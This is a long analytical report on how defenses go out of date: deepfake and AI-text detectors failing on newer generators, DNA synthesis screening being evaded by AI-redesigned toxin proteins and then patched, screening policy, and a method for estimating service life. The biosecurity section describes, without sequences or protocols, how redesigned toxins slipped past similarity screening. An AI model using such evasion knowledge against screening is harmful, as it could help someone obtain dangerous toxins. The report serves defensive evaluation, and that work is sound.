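Early detectors looked for mistakes a person could name, such as unnatural blinking, mouth movements or posture. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues point out that newer generators have largely stopped making these mistakes. They expect mismatches between voice and lips to disappear too. Detectors that rely on visible flaws are unlikely to last, because the people who build generators want to remove those flaws anyway.

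Current classifiers find their own cues when developers train a neural network on genuine and fake videos, much as they do for text, with the frames cropped to the face. The network mostly learns the traces that particular generators leave in single frames. Richings and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute built a detector from one network that examines individual frames and another that follows the results over time. The second network added only a few percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers replaced the frame network with one trained only on genuine faces, accuracy at sorting videos into real, face-swap, lip-sync and avatar fell from 94% to 65%.

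The frame network's training videos were labeled only as real or fake, but its internal representation also separated the different faking techniques. A network trained on older fakes, which included no avatars, placed avatars somewhere between genuine videos and face swaps. This is roughly what one would expect from a detector that recognizes particular techniques rather than fakes in general.

### A test on fakes from eight months later

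Richings and colleagues tested their detector on DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos of people talking that its makers update as new deepfake tools appear. Roughly half the videos are fake. Version 1.1 contains lip-sync fakes and face swaps, and version 2.0 adds avatars. The two versions share no people and no exact generation tools.

| Training data | Test data | Catch rate | False alarm rate | AUC |
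|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 | Version 1.1 | 98.7% | 2.7% | 0.997 |
| Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | 64.2% | 4.2% | 0.902 |
| Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.998 |
| Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | 97.8% | 24.2% | 0.945 |

According to the paper, six months of progress in deepfakes caused the drop from 98.7% to 64.2%. But it dates the first version of the dataset to August 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025, eight months later. The time between versions is also an imprecise measure of progress, because SimSwap, one of the face-swap tools in version 2.0, dates from 2020 and is older than some of the tools in version 1.1. Avatars make up just over half of the fakes in version 2.0's test set, so much of the loss may come from a technique that was missing from the training data rather than from improvements in familiar ones.

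The newer detector caught nearly all the fakes in the older version 1.1, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the genuine videos as fake.

On the newer fakes, the older detector's catch rate fell by more than 34 percentage points, but its AUC fell by less than 0.1. The newer fakes received lower scores than the older ones, and more than a third fell below the threshold for flagging a video as fake. AUC fell much less because it depends on how the detector ranks videos, not on the threshold, and the detector still scored most new fakes higher than most genuine videos.

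Lowering the threshold would recover only part of the loss. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos would catch about three-quarters of the new fakes. Whatever the distribution, the published figures imply that getting back to 98.7% would mean flagging at least 17% of genuine videos, and probably far more. Choosing a new threshold also requires labeled examples of the new fakes, and someone who has those can retrain the detector instead.

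Retraining worked very well when there was enough material. The detector trained on version 2.0 caught 99.2% of that version's fakes. To find out how much material is enough, Richings and colleagues trained the frame network on growing portions of version 2.0, starting from either the old detector's weights or those of a general-purpose image classifier. The old detector's weights gave better results when the new examples covered only a few dozen people, but the general-purpose weights did better from about 100 people onward. Each person appears in dozens of videos, so 100 people means thousands of clips.

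The old weights probably hurt performance because they had specialized in traces that the new fakes lacked. The difference was largest for avatars. With half of the new training data, the network's F1 score on avatars was 81% after a fresh start and 62% with the old weights. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct. A developer might reasonably patch the old detector in the first weeks after a new tool appears and rebuild it once enough examples are available.

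### Whether old training data helps with future fakes

In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on six deepfake datasets from 2018 to 2024, one at a time in order of release. They tried 618 combinations of training method and settings on four neural networks, all small enough to run on most smartphones. After each dataset, they tested the detector on the datasets it had already trained on and on those still to come.

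Detectors did little better than guessing on future datasets, and sometimes worse, with average AUCs between about 0.47 and 0.57. The best AUC any detector achieved on the next dataset was 0.594, and Fontana and colleagues estimate that this small advantage over guessing roughly halves with each further dataset. They propose that every generator leaves a unique signature that does not transfer, so "deepfake detection cannot be generalized through static training".

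Their results on updating are more encouraging. Incremental updates took about 155 times less computing time than retraining on everything. The best incrementally updated detector had an AUC of 0.932 on all six datasets, compared with 0.960 for the same network after full retraining. It avoided forgetting old fakes partly by training again on stored examples. Without any measures against forgetting, the same network reached only 0.777. But full retraining took at most about three days on a single consumer graphics card, so a well-funded developer may not need the time saved.

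The evidence for unique signatures is weaker than one would expect from the number of simulations, because all 618 combinations used the same six datasets, whose subject matter changes along with their dates. The first four contain faces, while the last two, COCOFake and CIFAKE, contain general images, and few of CIFAKE's show people. COCOFake and CIFAKE also both include images from the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. If detection depended on the generator's signature, a detector trained on COCOFake should have done well on CIFAKE, but no detector scored above 0.594 on any next dataset. The change in content, or the weakness of small networks, must explain much of the failure.

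In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) report nearly the opposite result. They trained a detector called GenD on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of fakes made with four techniques, and tested it on 14 other benchmarks released between 2019 and 2025. Its three versions had average AUCs of 0.912 to 0.916.

GenD starts from a large image model with about 300 million parameters and adjusts only 0.03% of them. Adjusting all of them made the detector memorize its training data and do worse on other data. The training data pairs each fake with the genuine video it was made from. Since both show the same background, the network can't use scenery to tell them apart and must learn the marks of manipulation. Having varied fakes in the training data mattered more than having recent ones. A version trained only on DeepSpeak 2.0 did poorly on several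 older benchmarks, while the one trained on the varied 2019 fakes did well on many recent ones.

Training on recent data still helped detectors catch recent fakes. GenD's AUC on DeepSpeak 2.0 was only 0.78 to 0.79, while a much simpler detector from Richings and colleagues, trained on the previous version of DeepSpeak, reached 0.902.

GenD is a counterexample to the claim that static training cannot generalize. But all 14 benchmarks consist of manipulated faces, and a benchmark released in 2025 can contain fakes from much older tools. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on GenD, provide a harder test in *DF26*. They collected 271 genuine clips of a person speaking and made 2,420 fully synthetic counterparts with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. GenD's three versions had AUCs of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.70 on these videos. One competing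 detector had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, meaning it usually rated the genuine video as more suspicious than the fake.

Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best version of GenD on clips of official statements, using only 71 fakes, all from Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. On other kinds of scenes, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 for videos from Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 for those from Google's Veo 3.1, although it had trained on neither generator. For Kling 3.0, it stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on fakes from Alibaba's Wan 2.2 instead left the average AUC nearly unchanged, and retraining on fakes from Lightricks' LTX 2.3 lowered it.

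Some generators evidently share traces, so Fontana and colleagues are wrong that every signature is unique. Their practical warning still holds, because nobody could have known beforehand that training on HunyuanVideo would help a classifier detect fakes from Grok Imagine but not from Kling. A buyer should expect some protection against new versions of familiar techniques, but very little against a new kind of fake until someone has tested the classifier on it.

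Detectors fail in the same way on fake footage of crises. According to *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), seven detectors had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, compared with 5% for flagging videos at random.

People did poorly on Shykula and colleagues' videos too. Volunteers, mostly technical students, recognized 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine clips. When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, they flagged 25.2% of the results, about the same rate as for genuine clips. Yet three of the detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on these fakes. Fakes can therefore look real to people without having converged with real video, and a new classifier may still be able to learn the difference.

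### Deepfakes collected from the internet

Most of these tests use fakes that researchers made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) instead uses files that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each medium, and also retrained them on 60% of the material and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models as of December 2024.

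| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open detectors on their original tests (AUC) | 0.87–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |
| The same detectors on the 2024 material (AUC) | 0.50–0.63 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Best open detector after retraining (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Best commercial model (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Best commercial model's catch rate | 77% | 84% | 71% |
| Its approximate false alarm rate | 21% | 7% | 1% |

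The false alarm rates in the last row follow from the published precision and catch rates. The commercial models differ more in these rates than in accuracy, which was 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The image model almost never flagged a genuine picture but missed nearly three in ten fakes. The video model flagged a fifth of the genuine videos, which few newsrooms or platforms could accept.

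Chandra and colleagues summarize the open detectors' losses as relative drops in AUC (the difference divided by the original AUC) of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Recalculating the drops from the individual results gives 48% or 49% for audio and 45% for images, but only 41% for video. The percentages are also easy to misread because guessing already scores 0.5, so a detector that falls from 1 to 0.5 has lost half its AUC but all its ability to tell real from fake. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the detectors as losing roughly half their AUC, which readers might take to mean that half of their ability remained.

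The comparison with human analysts is weaker than it looks. Chandra and colleagues put analysts' accuracy at 90% or more, but they inferred this from how often a second labeler disagreed with the first (6.6% to 9% of the time) rather than measuring it. This method misses errors that both labelers made. The labelers could also search for the original source and read fact-checks, and they left out any file they couldn't settle. For some audio, they labeled a file fake only if at least two commercial detectors did, which gives detectors an advantage on that part of the test.

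Commercial models did much better than the open detectors as published, but this is little evidence of secret technology, because retraining brought open video and audio detectors close to the best commercial ones. Images seemed to be the exception until Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned one of the same open methods more carefully and raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%, one point below the best commercial model. A funder who has recent labeled examples and a competent engineer may not need to buy a commercial detector.

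### Newer fakes or messier material

The 2024 files contain newer fakes than the older benchmarks, and the files are messier, with compression, captions, background music or several people in view. Either difference could explain the poor results. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found that shrinking or enhancing fakes could sharply reduce a detector's accuracy even when the generator stayed the same.

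Chandra and colleagues' error analysis helps separate the two causes. Two open detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technology behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Retraining on the 2024 material narrowed the gap to 5%. For videos in which only some of the faces were fake, the gap narrowed less, from 31% to 17%. For videos with changes outside the face, it widened from 17% to 35%, because the detectors had improved mainly on other videos. Retrained audio detectors were still 18% less accurate when music was playing.

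Retraining thus seems to work fairly well against new generators but rather badly on material the detector was not designed to handle. A funder who pays for regular updates should not expect them to fix the second problem. The split is only approximate, since many errors had no characteristic a person could identify.

The best evidence that newer fakes are harder to detect in actual use comes from *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026). It uses 10,866 AI-generated images posted on X between 2023 and 2025 and, for each year, an equal number of genuine images posted with misleading captions. Both groups had passed through X, so ordinary compression and resizing should have affected both.

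RINE, a specialized detector, caught 74.7% of the fakes from early 2023 but 39.3% of those from late 2025. Another, B-Free, fell from 70.7% to 41.7%. False alarms stayed fairly stable, which suggests that detection fell because the fakes changed, not because image quality declined overall. Neither detector was very good to begin with. Judging from its accuracy figures, RINE wrongly flagged about 26% of genuine images at the start. By late 2025 it flagged about 31% of genuine images and 39% of fakes, only a little better than chance.

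General-purpose models did better but also declined. The share of fakes that Google's Gemma 3 caught fell from 82% to 62%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the most accurate overall, catching 55% of fakes with a false alarm rate of 15%. None of these models received updates during the test, so the results don't show how well a regularly updated detector would hold up.

The labels are imperfect. Chrysidis and colleagues based them on notes that X users wrote about misleading posts, and sorted the notes with keywords and with Gemma 3 itself. A manual check agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images. Some note writers had consulted AI tools, so the sample may contain too many fakes that such tools recognize. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't obviously explain why the performance of all the models declined.

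The decline is also an average, and individual generators can depart from it. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compared 21 generators from 2016 to 2024 and found a correlation of −0.30 between a generator's release date and how well the detector performed on it. With so few generators, a correlation that weak could be due to chance.

### Political deepfakes and commercial tools

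Political fakes are one of the main reasons governments and platforms want detectors. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated on social media since 2018, mostly in the United States. The best of 12 academic detectors had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos.

Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial image tools in September 2025. Four had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.96, and the other five ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. On video, the best of three commercial tools reached 0.78, while OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, reached 0.85. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid general-purpose models may benefit from looking up information online. If so, these models may do worse on a fake that nobody has discussed online yet.

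Accuracy is a particularly bad measure here because most of the files are fake. A program that called everything fake would be right about 86% of the time on images and 82% on videos. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat that, and none of the three video tools did. The sample includes only about 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos, so a single mistake on a genuine file changes a tool's false alarm rate by about three percentage points.

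Three detectors from a finished US government research program did worst on images, where one missed 99% of the fakes. Lin and colleagues describe detectors from only a few years ago as largely obsolete and note that these may no longer receive updates. Obsolescence is plausible, but they also point out that developers built many of the detectors for specific techniques under laboratory conditions, so these may never have worked well on political fakes.

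Hive's current video tool had the highest AUC of the three commercial video tools, 0.78, but its threshold was badly placed. It missed 66% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about three of the 32 genuine videos. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, but Lin and colleagues observe that users rarely have reliable labels to choose one, and that the best setting may change as the mix of fakes changes. Buyers of such a tool therefore need a steady supply of recent, labeled examples, even if the vendor does all the retraining.

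## How screening of DNA orders has held up

Laboratories order custom DNA online, and most of the large companies that make it check each order for dangerous sequences before shipping. Synthesis turns a digital design into physical material, so refusing an order can stop someone who already has the design. The practice began after researchers synthesized poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count this sale among the episodes that pushed the industry to act. Companies then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium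 to agree on a common standard, partly so that customers couldn't shop around for a supplier that didn't check.

Screening software compares an ordered sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. Companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) describes screening as a rule-out test, meant to establish that an order is safe. In practice, screening can rule out only known threats and their close relatives.

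Screening DNA orders by sequence similarity can weaken even if nobody tries to defeat it. As biologists study pathogens, they keep adding related sequences to the reference databases. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), this makes it harder for similarity searches to single out the dangerous ones. Changes in human writing cause the same kind of problem for text detectors.

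### Why a redesigned protein can escape the list

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. Many different chains fold into nearly the same shape. Related proteins in distant species, for example, often do the same job even though much of the chain has changed. AI programs can design such alternative chains, which is useful in medicine, but a toxin redesigned this way might keep its structure while its sequence no longer resembles that of the listed toxin.

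Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, where the words change but the meaning stays the same. Software that compares the words will find little in common between the two versions.

### The Paraphrase Project

In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin to evade screening software. In the first test, described in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, Horvitz, Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann and protein designer David Baker generated variants of one toxin on a computer and sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 variants through it, and it caught almost none.

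Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, extended the test to 72 proteins of concern, more than 70,000 computer-generated variants and four screening tools. Before the patches, the results seem to have been more mixed than in the first test. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that "not all" of the tools could reliably detect the redesigned sequences, which suggests that some could. After the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original proteins.

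The 97% covers only the variants that software predicted were likely to work, and the detection rate for all 70,000 should be lower. The more a redesign differs from the original, the harder it is for a comparison tool to recognize, but the less likely the protein is to fold properly and work. Counting only the promising variants therefore leaves out many of the hardest to detect. This is reasonable, since a sequence that produces a useless protein is no threat and flagging it wastes a reviewer's time, but it makes the 97% depend on the software's predictions.

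The figure is also an average over four tools, so a company that relies on one of them needs to know that tool's catch rate and false alarm rate.

### From the first test to publication

Finding the problem took a few weeks at most. According to Horvitz's project page, *The Paraphrase Project*, he and colleagues ran the first test while preparing for a workshop in October 2023, and his technical report with Wittmann is dated October 27. At the workshop, an official from the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute the paper.

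They then treated the discovery like a "zero-day", the cybersecurity term for a previously unknown flaw. As computer emergency response teams do, they worked on a repair confidentially with a small group of companies and experts before telling the public. Beal found that his software depended on long matches with the listed toxin, and realized it could instead look for structurally important parts that the redesigns had preserved. While the companies changed their software, Horvitz and Wittmann generated new sequences to test it, as an attacker would.

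Neither Microsoft nor The Tech gives a date for the patches, but The Tech reports that they were deployed before the debate over publication, which involved weeks of meetings with government agencies and biosecurity experts. The journal *Science* then rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, though the vagueness was more or less intentional. The paper appeared on October 2, 2025, just over 23 months after the technical report.

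Finding the flaw took less than a month, while fixing and disclosing it took nearly two years. Pangram updated its text detector about ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because Pangram did not have to negotiate with a journal, persuade several competitors to change their products or worry that explaining the flaw would help someone make a toxin.

Controlled access solved the publication problem. Horvitz endowed a nonprofit group to set levels of access to the sensitive material and decide how much to share with each person. It was the first time *Science* had published a paper on these terms. The arrangement lets other researchers check the work without giving the details to everyone. The two years of confidentiality probably also delayed some repairs, because software developers outside the group could not fix a flaw they hadn't heard about.

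### Whether the variants would work

Nobody made any of the proteins, so the study did not show that any variant was toxic. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology, made this point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*. He thinks the risk is serious, but notes that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the variants may be impractical to produce.

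Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later studied the question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) summarize the result as showing that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both keeps working and differs enough from the original to escape the patched software.

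If that holds for toxins, the 3% overstates the remaining danger, because few of the variants that still pass would work. The original flaw may still have been dangerous. Before the patches, a variant could get through with smaller differences from the listed protein, so more working proteins might have escaped detection. The experiment covered only particular tools and stand-in proteins, and the design tools will improve.

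### How long the patch will last

The follow-up by Wittmann and colleagues, published in July 2026, nine months after the *Science* paper, looks at first like evidence that the patches have lasted. They cut about 5,500 sequences from the original study into short pieces and checked whether the patched tools would still flag at least one piece of each. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, even on pieces of 50 nucleotides (DNA letters). One of the remaining two missed too many dangerous pieces, and the second flagged too many harmless ones. Alternative versions of both did better.

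This is good news about short pieces, but it is very little evidence of how long the patches will keep working. The sequences came from the original study, so the patches weren't tested against any newer design tool. The researchers also used only variants that at least three of the four tools had flagged at full length. This is a bit like testing a text detector on shorter excerpts from a familiar model, when the worry is how it will perform on the next release.

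A buyer can't use the results to choose a product, because the paper identifies the tools only by number. Several of its authors work for companies that make screening software or DNA. They know the subject, but an independent test would be more convincing.

Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by sequence to become less effective as design tools improve, even with the patches. They write that existing software would fail against tools that could design working proteins with minimal resemblance to natural ones, though they think current design models are largely incapable of this. They recommend testing the screening software repeatedly against new design tools but do not predict when it will fail.

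Outside experts don't give one either. Francesco Aprile, a biological chemist at Imperial College London, called the patches a practical and timely safeguard and a foundation for further improvement. Daniel McCluskey, who works on detecting airborne biological agents, saw something "to be aware of, but not to be alarmed about", though he thinks predicting which proteins people might create will be a significant challenge. Krasnogor wants society to act before AI makes the laboratory work easier and cheaper too. Microsoft reports that Horvitz imagines screening software receiving regular patches in the background, as Windows does.

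It is also hard to estimate how long screening by similarity worked before the patch. Horvitz's team found the software vulnerable in October 2023, but it may have become vulnerable some time earlier. Although this kind of screening had existed for most of two decades by then, AI could not redesign proteins well for much of that period, so the long record is weak evidence that screening is more durable than a text detector.

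Still, this is a fairly clear case of obsolescence followed by a successful repair. The old software still works against natural sequences, but nobody had built it to handle the kind of threat that new design tools created. Developers then recovered most of the lost protection by changing what their programs looked for, without replacing the databases, the ordering systems or the basic method of comparison.

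I would not expect every repair to go this well.

The defenders found the flaw before any known attack and had time to repair it while no opponent was adapting to each new version. DNA screening is also harder to probe than a text detector, because someone who submits a suspicious order may have to explain it to the company or the FBI, while a student can run an essay through a detector as many times as needed.

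### Screening by what a protein does

Screening might stay effective for longer if it predicted what a protein does and flagged dangerous functions, whether or not the protein resembles anything on a list. A designer can change a toxin's sequence, but the result has to remain toxic to be useful as a weapon. Abel and colleagues argue for building such a system.

Abel and colleagues start their argument from the number of possible proteins. Life uses 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 75 has 20⁷⁵ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷. They cite evidence that fewer than one in 10¹¹ sequences may perform even a simple binding function. At that rate there could still be around 10⁸⁶ working sequences, far too many to list. But they all have to fold into a suitable shape and fit their target, and these constraints produce patterns that a model can learn from examples.

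Predicting everything an unfamiliar protein might do is very hard, but screening software only needs to determine whether it can confidently rule out a particular harmful function. Abel and colleagues therefore propose small specialist models, each trained on proteins with and without a given function. A model would clear a sequence only if it could rule the function out, and would send likely and uncertain cases to a reviewer. The researchers would start with protein toxins, whose workings biologists understand comparatively well, and leave more complicated functions for later.

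False alarms could add up as more models are used, as they did when Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 text detectors together. Abel and colleagues recognize that many independent models may scale poorly, and suggest eventually moving to models that each predict several properties.

It is also uncertain how much longer this defense would last. A function predictor is a trained model, and most of the laboratory data available for training comes from natural proteins or their close mutants. Abel and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in knowledge about how such models fail on unfamiliar sequences, and deepfake classifiers have done badly on unfamiliar inputs. Short pieces of DNA are even harder to screen, because they may not contain enough information for any model to predict the function of the whole.

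Some current products include elements of function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no system built to predict function directly was ready for operational use. Abel and colleagues want secure institutions to develop these models, since data on which changes preserve a toxin's effect could help an attacker, and they expect developers to keep retraining them. Funders should therefore treat function-based screening as research that may make renewals less frequent, and keep paying for the patched software in the meantime.

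### Screening rules in late 2026

Screening rules can go out of date along with the software. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies based on lists may quickly become obsolete as AI makes it easier to generate sequences that evade screening. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* similarly criticizes the US, UK, EU and New Zealand for still relying mainly on comparing orders with databases of pathogen sequences.

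The US has changed its screening policy twice in under three years. Its 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. A second stage, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50 and added sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they didn't come from a listed organism. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued it on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

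Under the new policy, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

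The policy provides for updates better than its formal timetable suggests. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the government must review the policy at least every four years. Four years is a long time for a defense against AI, and roughly twice as long as the Paraphrase Project took from first test to publication. But NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test the screening tools by trying to defeat them. If it runs these tests often and with current design software, developers will have to keep their products up to date between reviews.

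However, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford is not certain the money will arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. Without money for new tests, a verification program could certify tools that have been tested only against older threats.

The policy also does not cover privately funded buyers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the requirements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the final law to cover every supplier, require a review of the rules every two years and authorize NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences.

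The UK published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary, so companies do not have to screen orders or update their software. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit companies according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of global annual revenue. They expect adoption in 2027, so the proposal does not yet require anyone to screen. Auditors would discover that a screening tool was outdated only if they tested it on recent designs.

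Even a well-maintained screening tool works only at the companies that use it. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. US rules can reach some of the others because foreign suppliers want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that requirements for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Funders may therefore do more good by getting an existing tool into more companies than by raising its catch rate from 97% to 99%.

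王 also cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, since people can modify DNA without ordering it from a supplier. She would put more money into vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it began naturally or in a laboratory.

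## Estimating how long a defense will last and what renewal costs

A funder can get a rough idea of how often a defense will fail, and what each repair will cost, from how it would have coped with past releases. The estimate takes six steps:

1. Fix the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable false alarm rate before looking at any results.
2. Put the relevant AI models in order of release, and test the defense on each one after training it only on material that existed at the time.
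3. Record every release at which performance fell below the requirement.
4. Divide the number of failures by the number of releases, then multiply by the number of relevant releases a year. The result is the obsolescence rate, λ.
5. Estimate what a renewal costs and how long it takes, including the time before anyone notices the failure.
6. Give a range for λ as well as a best estimate, and list the assumptions behind it.

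An estimate of how long a defense will last depends heavily on how well it must perform, so that requirement has to come first. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on a vendor's past models and tested them on the next model's rewrites. The detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites at 18 of 20 releases, so a journal that required 85% would count two failures. Nine of those 18 results were below 95.4%, so a journal that required 95.4% would count 11.

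The false alarm limit determines how much genuine material the test needs. If a detector flags none of *n* genuine items, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 genuine items, and more if the detector flags any of them.

### Tests in release order

*AIGI-26* (2026) points out that most benchmarks mix generators of different ages, and that their scores reflect whichever versions existed when the dataset was built. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) instead orders 36 image generators by release date, from March 2017 to August 2024, and divides them into nine groups of four. A detector trains on the first group and is tested on the second, then trains on the first two and is tested on the third, and so on. Each generator supplies 4,000 images for training and 1,000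 for testing, alongside equal numbers of real photographs. The test images are also compressed, resized and cropped in ways common on social media.

The best detector Pellegrini and colleagues tried, built on a general-purpose image model called DINOv2, had an average AUC of 0.94 on the next group of generators. But performance dropped noticeably when the detectors were first tested on Stable Diffusion and, to a lesser extent, on forerunners such as Latent Diffusion. The smaller drop is more instructive because the forerunners appeared within about a month of the newest generators in the training data. The researchers report no such drop for the third group, although its last generator appeared 23 months after the newest one in training.

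These averages probably overstate the detectors' performance. DINOv2 came out in 2023, so most of the simulated detectors are built on a model that didn't exist at the date they represent. AUC can also stay high while the detection rate at a fixed threshold falls sharply, so a buyer should rerun this kind of test using their own performance requirement.

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors of AI-generated text on 29 versions of models from seven families. The versions were either vendors' updates or variants that developers had fine-tuned or shrunk. Each version produced 150 texts of each of five kinds, including news articles, stories and peer reviews. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that relies on word probabilities, had an average AUC of 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku but only 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which followed about seven months later. Between the same two versions,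 RADAR, a trained detector, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. Both detectors did slightly better on newer Qwen models than on older ones.

Yu and colleagues score each detector by dividing its average change in AUC by one plus the standard deviation of the changes, then multiplying by 100. The standard deviations are small compared with one, so the score is close to a plain average and can hide a large drop. Fast-DetectGPT scores −13 on the Haiku models even though its AUC fell by 0.26, apparently because the calculation also includes Claude 3 Opus, on which its AUC was only 0.04 lower. A list of the versions at which a detector fell below the requirement is more useful for estimating service life.

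Image detectors also differ in how well they work on newly released generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trained five detectors on the same data and tested them on 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. Its averages imply that one detector's AUC was about 0.10 lower on those 14 than on the older 19, while another's was no lower, though that detector was the weakest overall. One detector's failure record is therefore a poor guide to another's, even against the same generators.

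### From two collapses to a rate per year

Nakajima and Mizuno's study had two collapses in 20 new versions, a failure rate of 10% per release. With so few failures, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The chance of seeing two or more collapses in 20 releases would be only 2.5% if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, as would the chance of seeing two or fewer if it were at the top.

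The release pace converts this into years:

λ = failure rate per release × relevant releases a year

The three vendors in the study released 11 of the tested versions in the year to August 9, 2026. That gives a λ of 1.1, or an average service life of about 11 months. Given the interval for the failure rate, the average could be anywhere from three and a half months to seven years.

Even if the 10% were exactly right, most detectors wouldn't last 11 months. The chance of surviving 11 releases in a row is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. Half of all detectors would fail within about seven months, but a few long-lived ones raise the average. For the journal that requires a catch rate of 95.4%, the failure rate is 55% per release, λ is about 6 and the average service life is two months.

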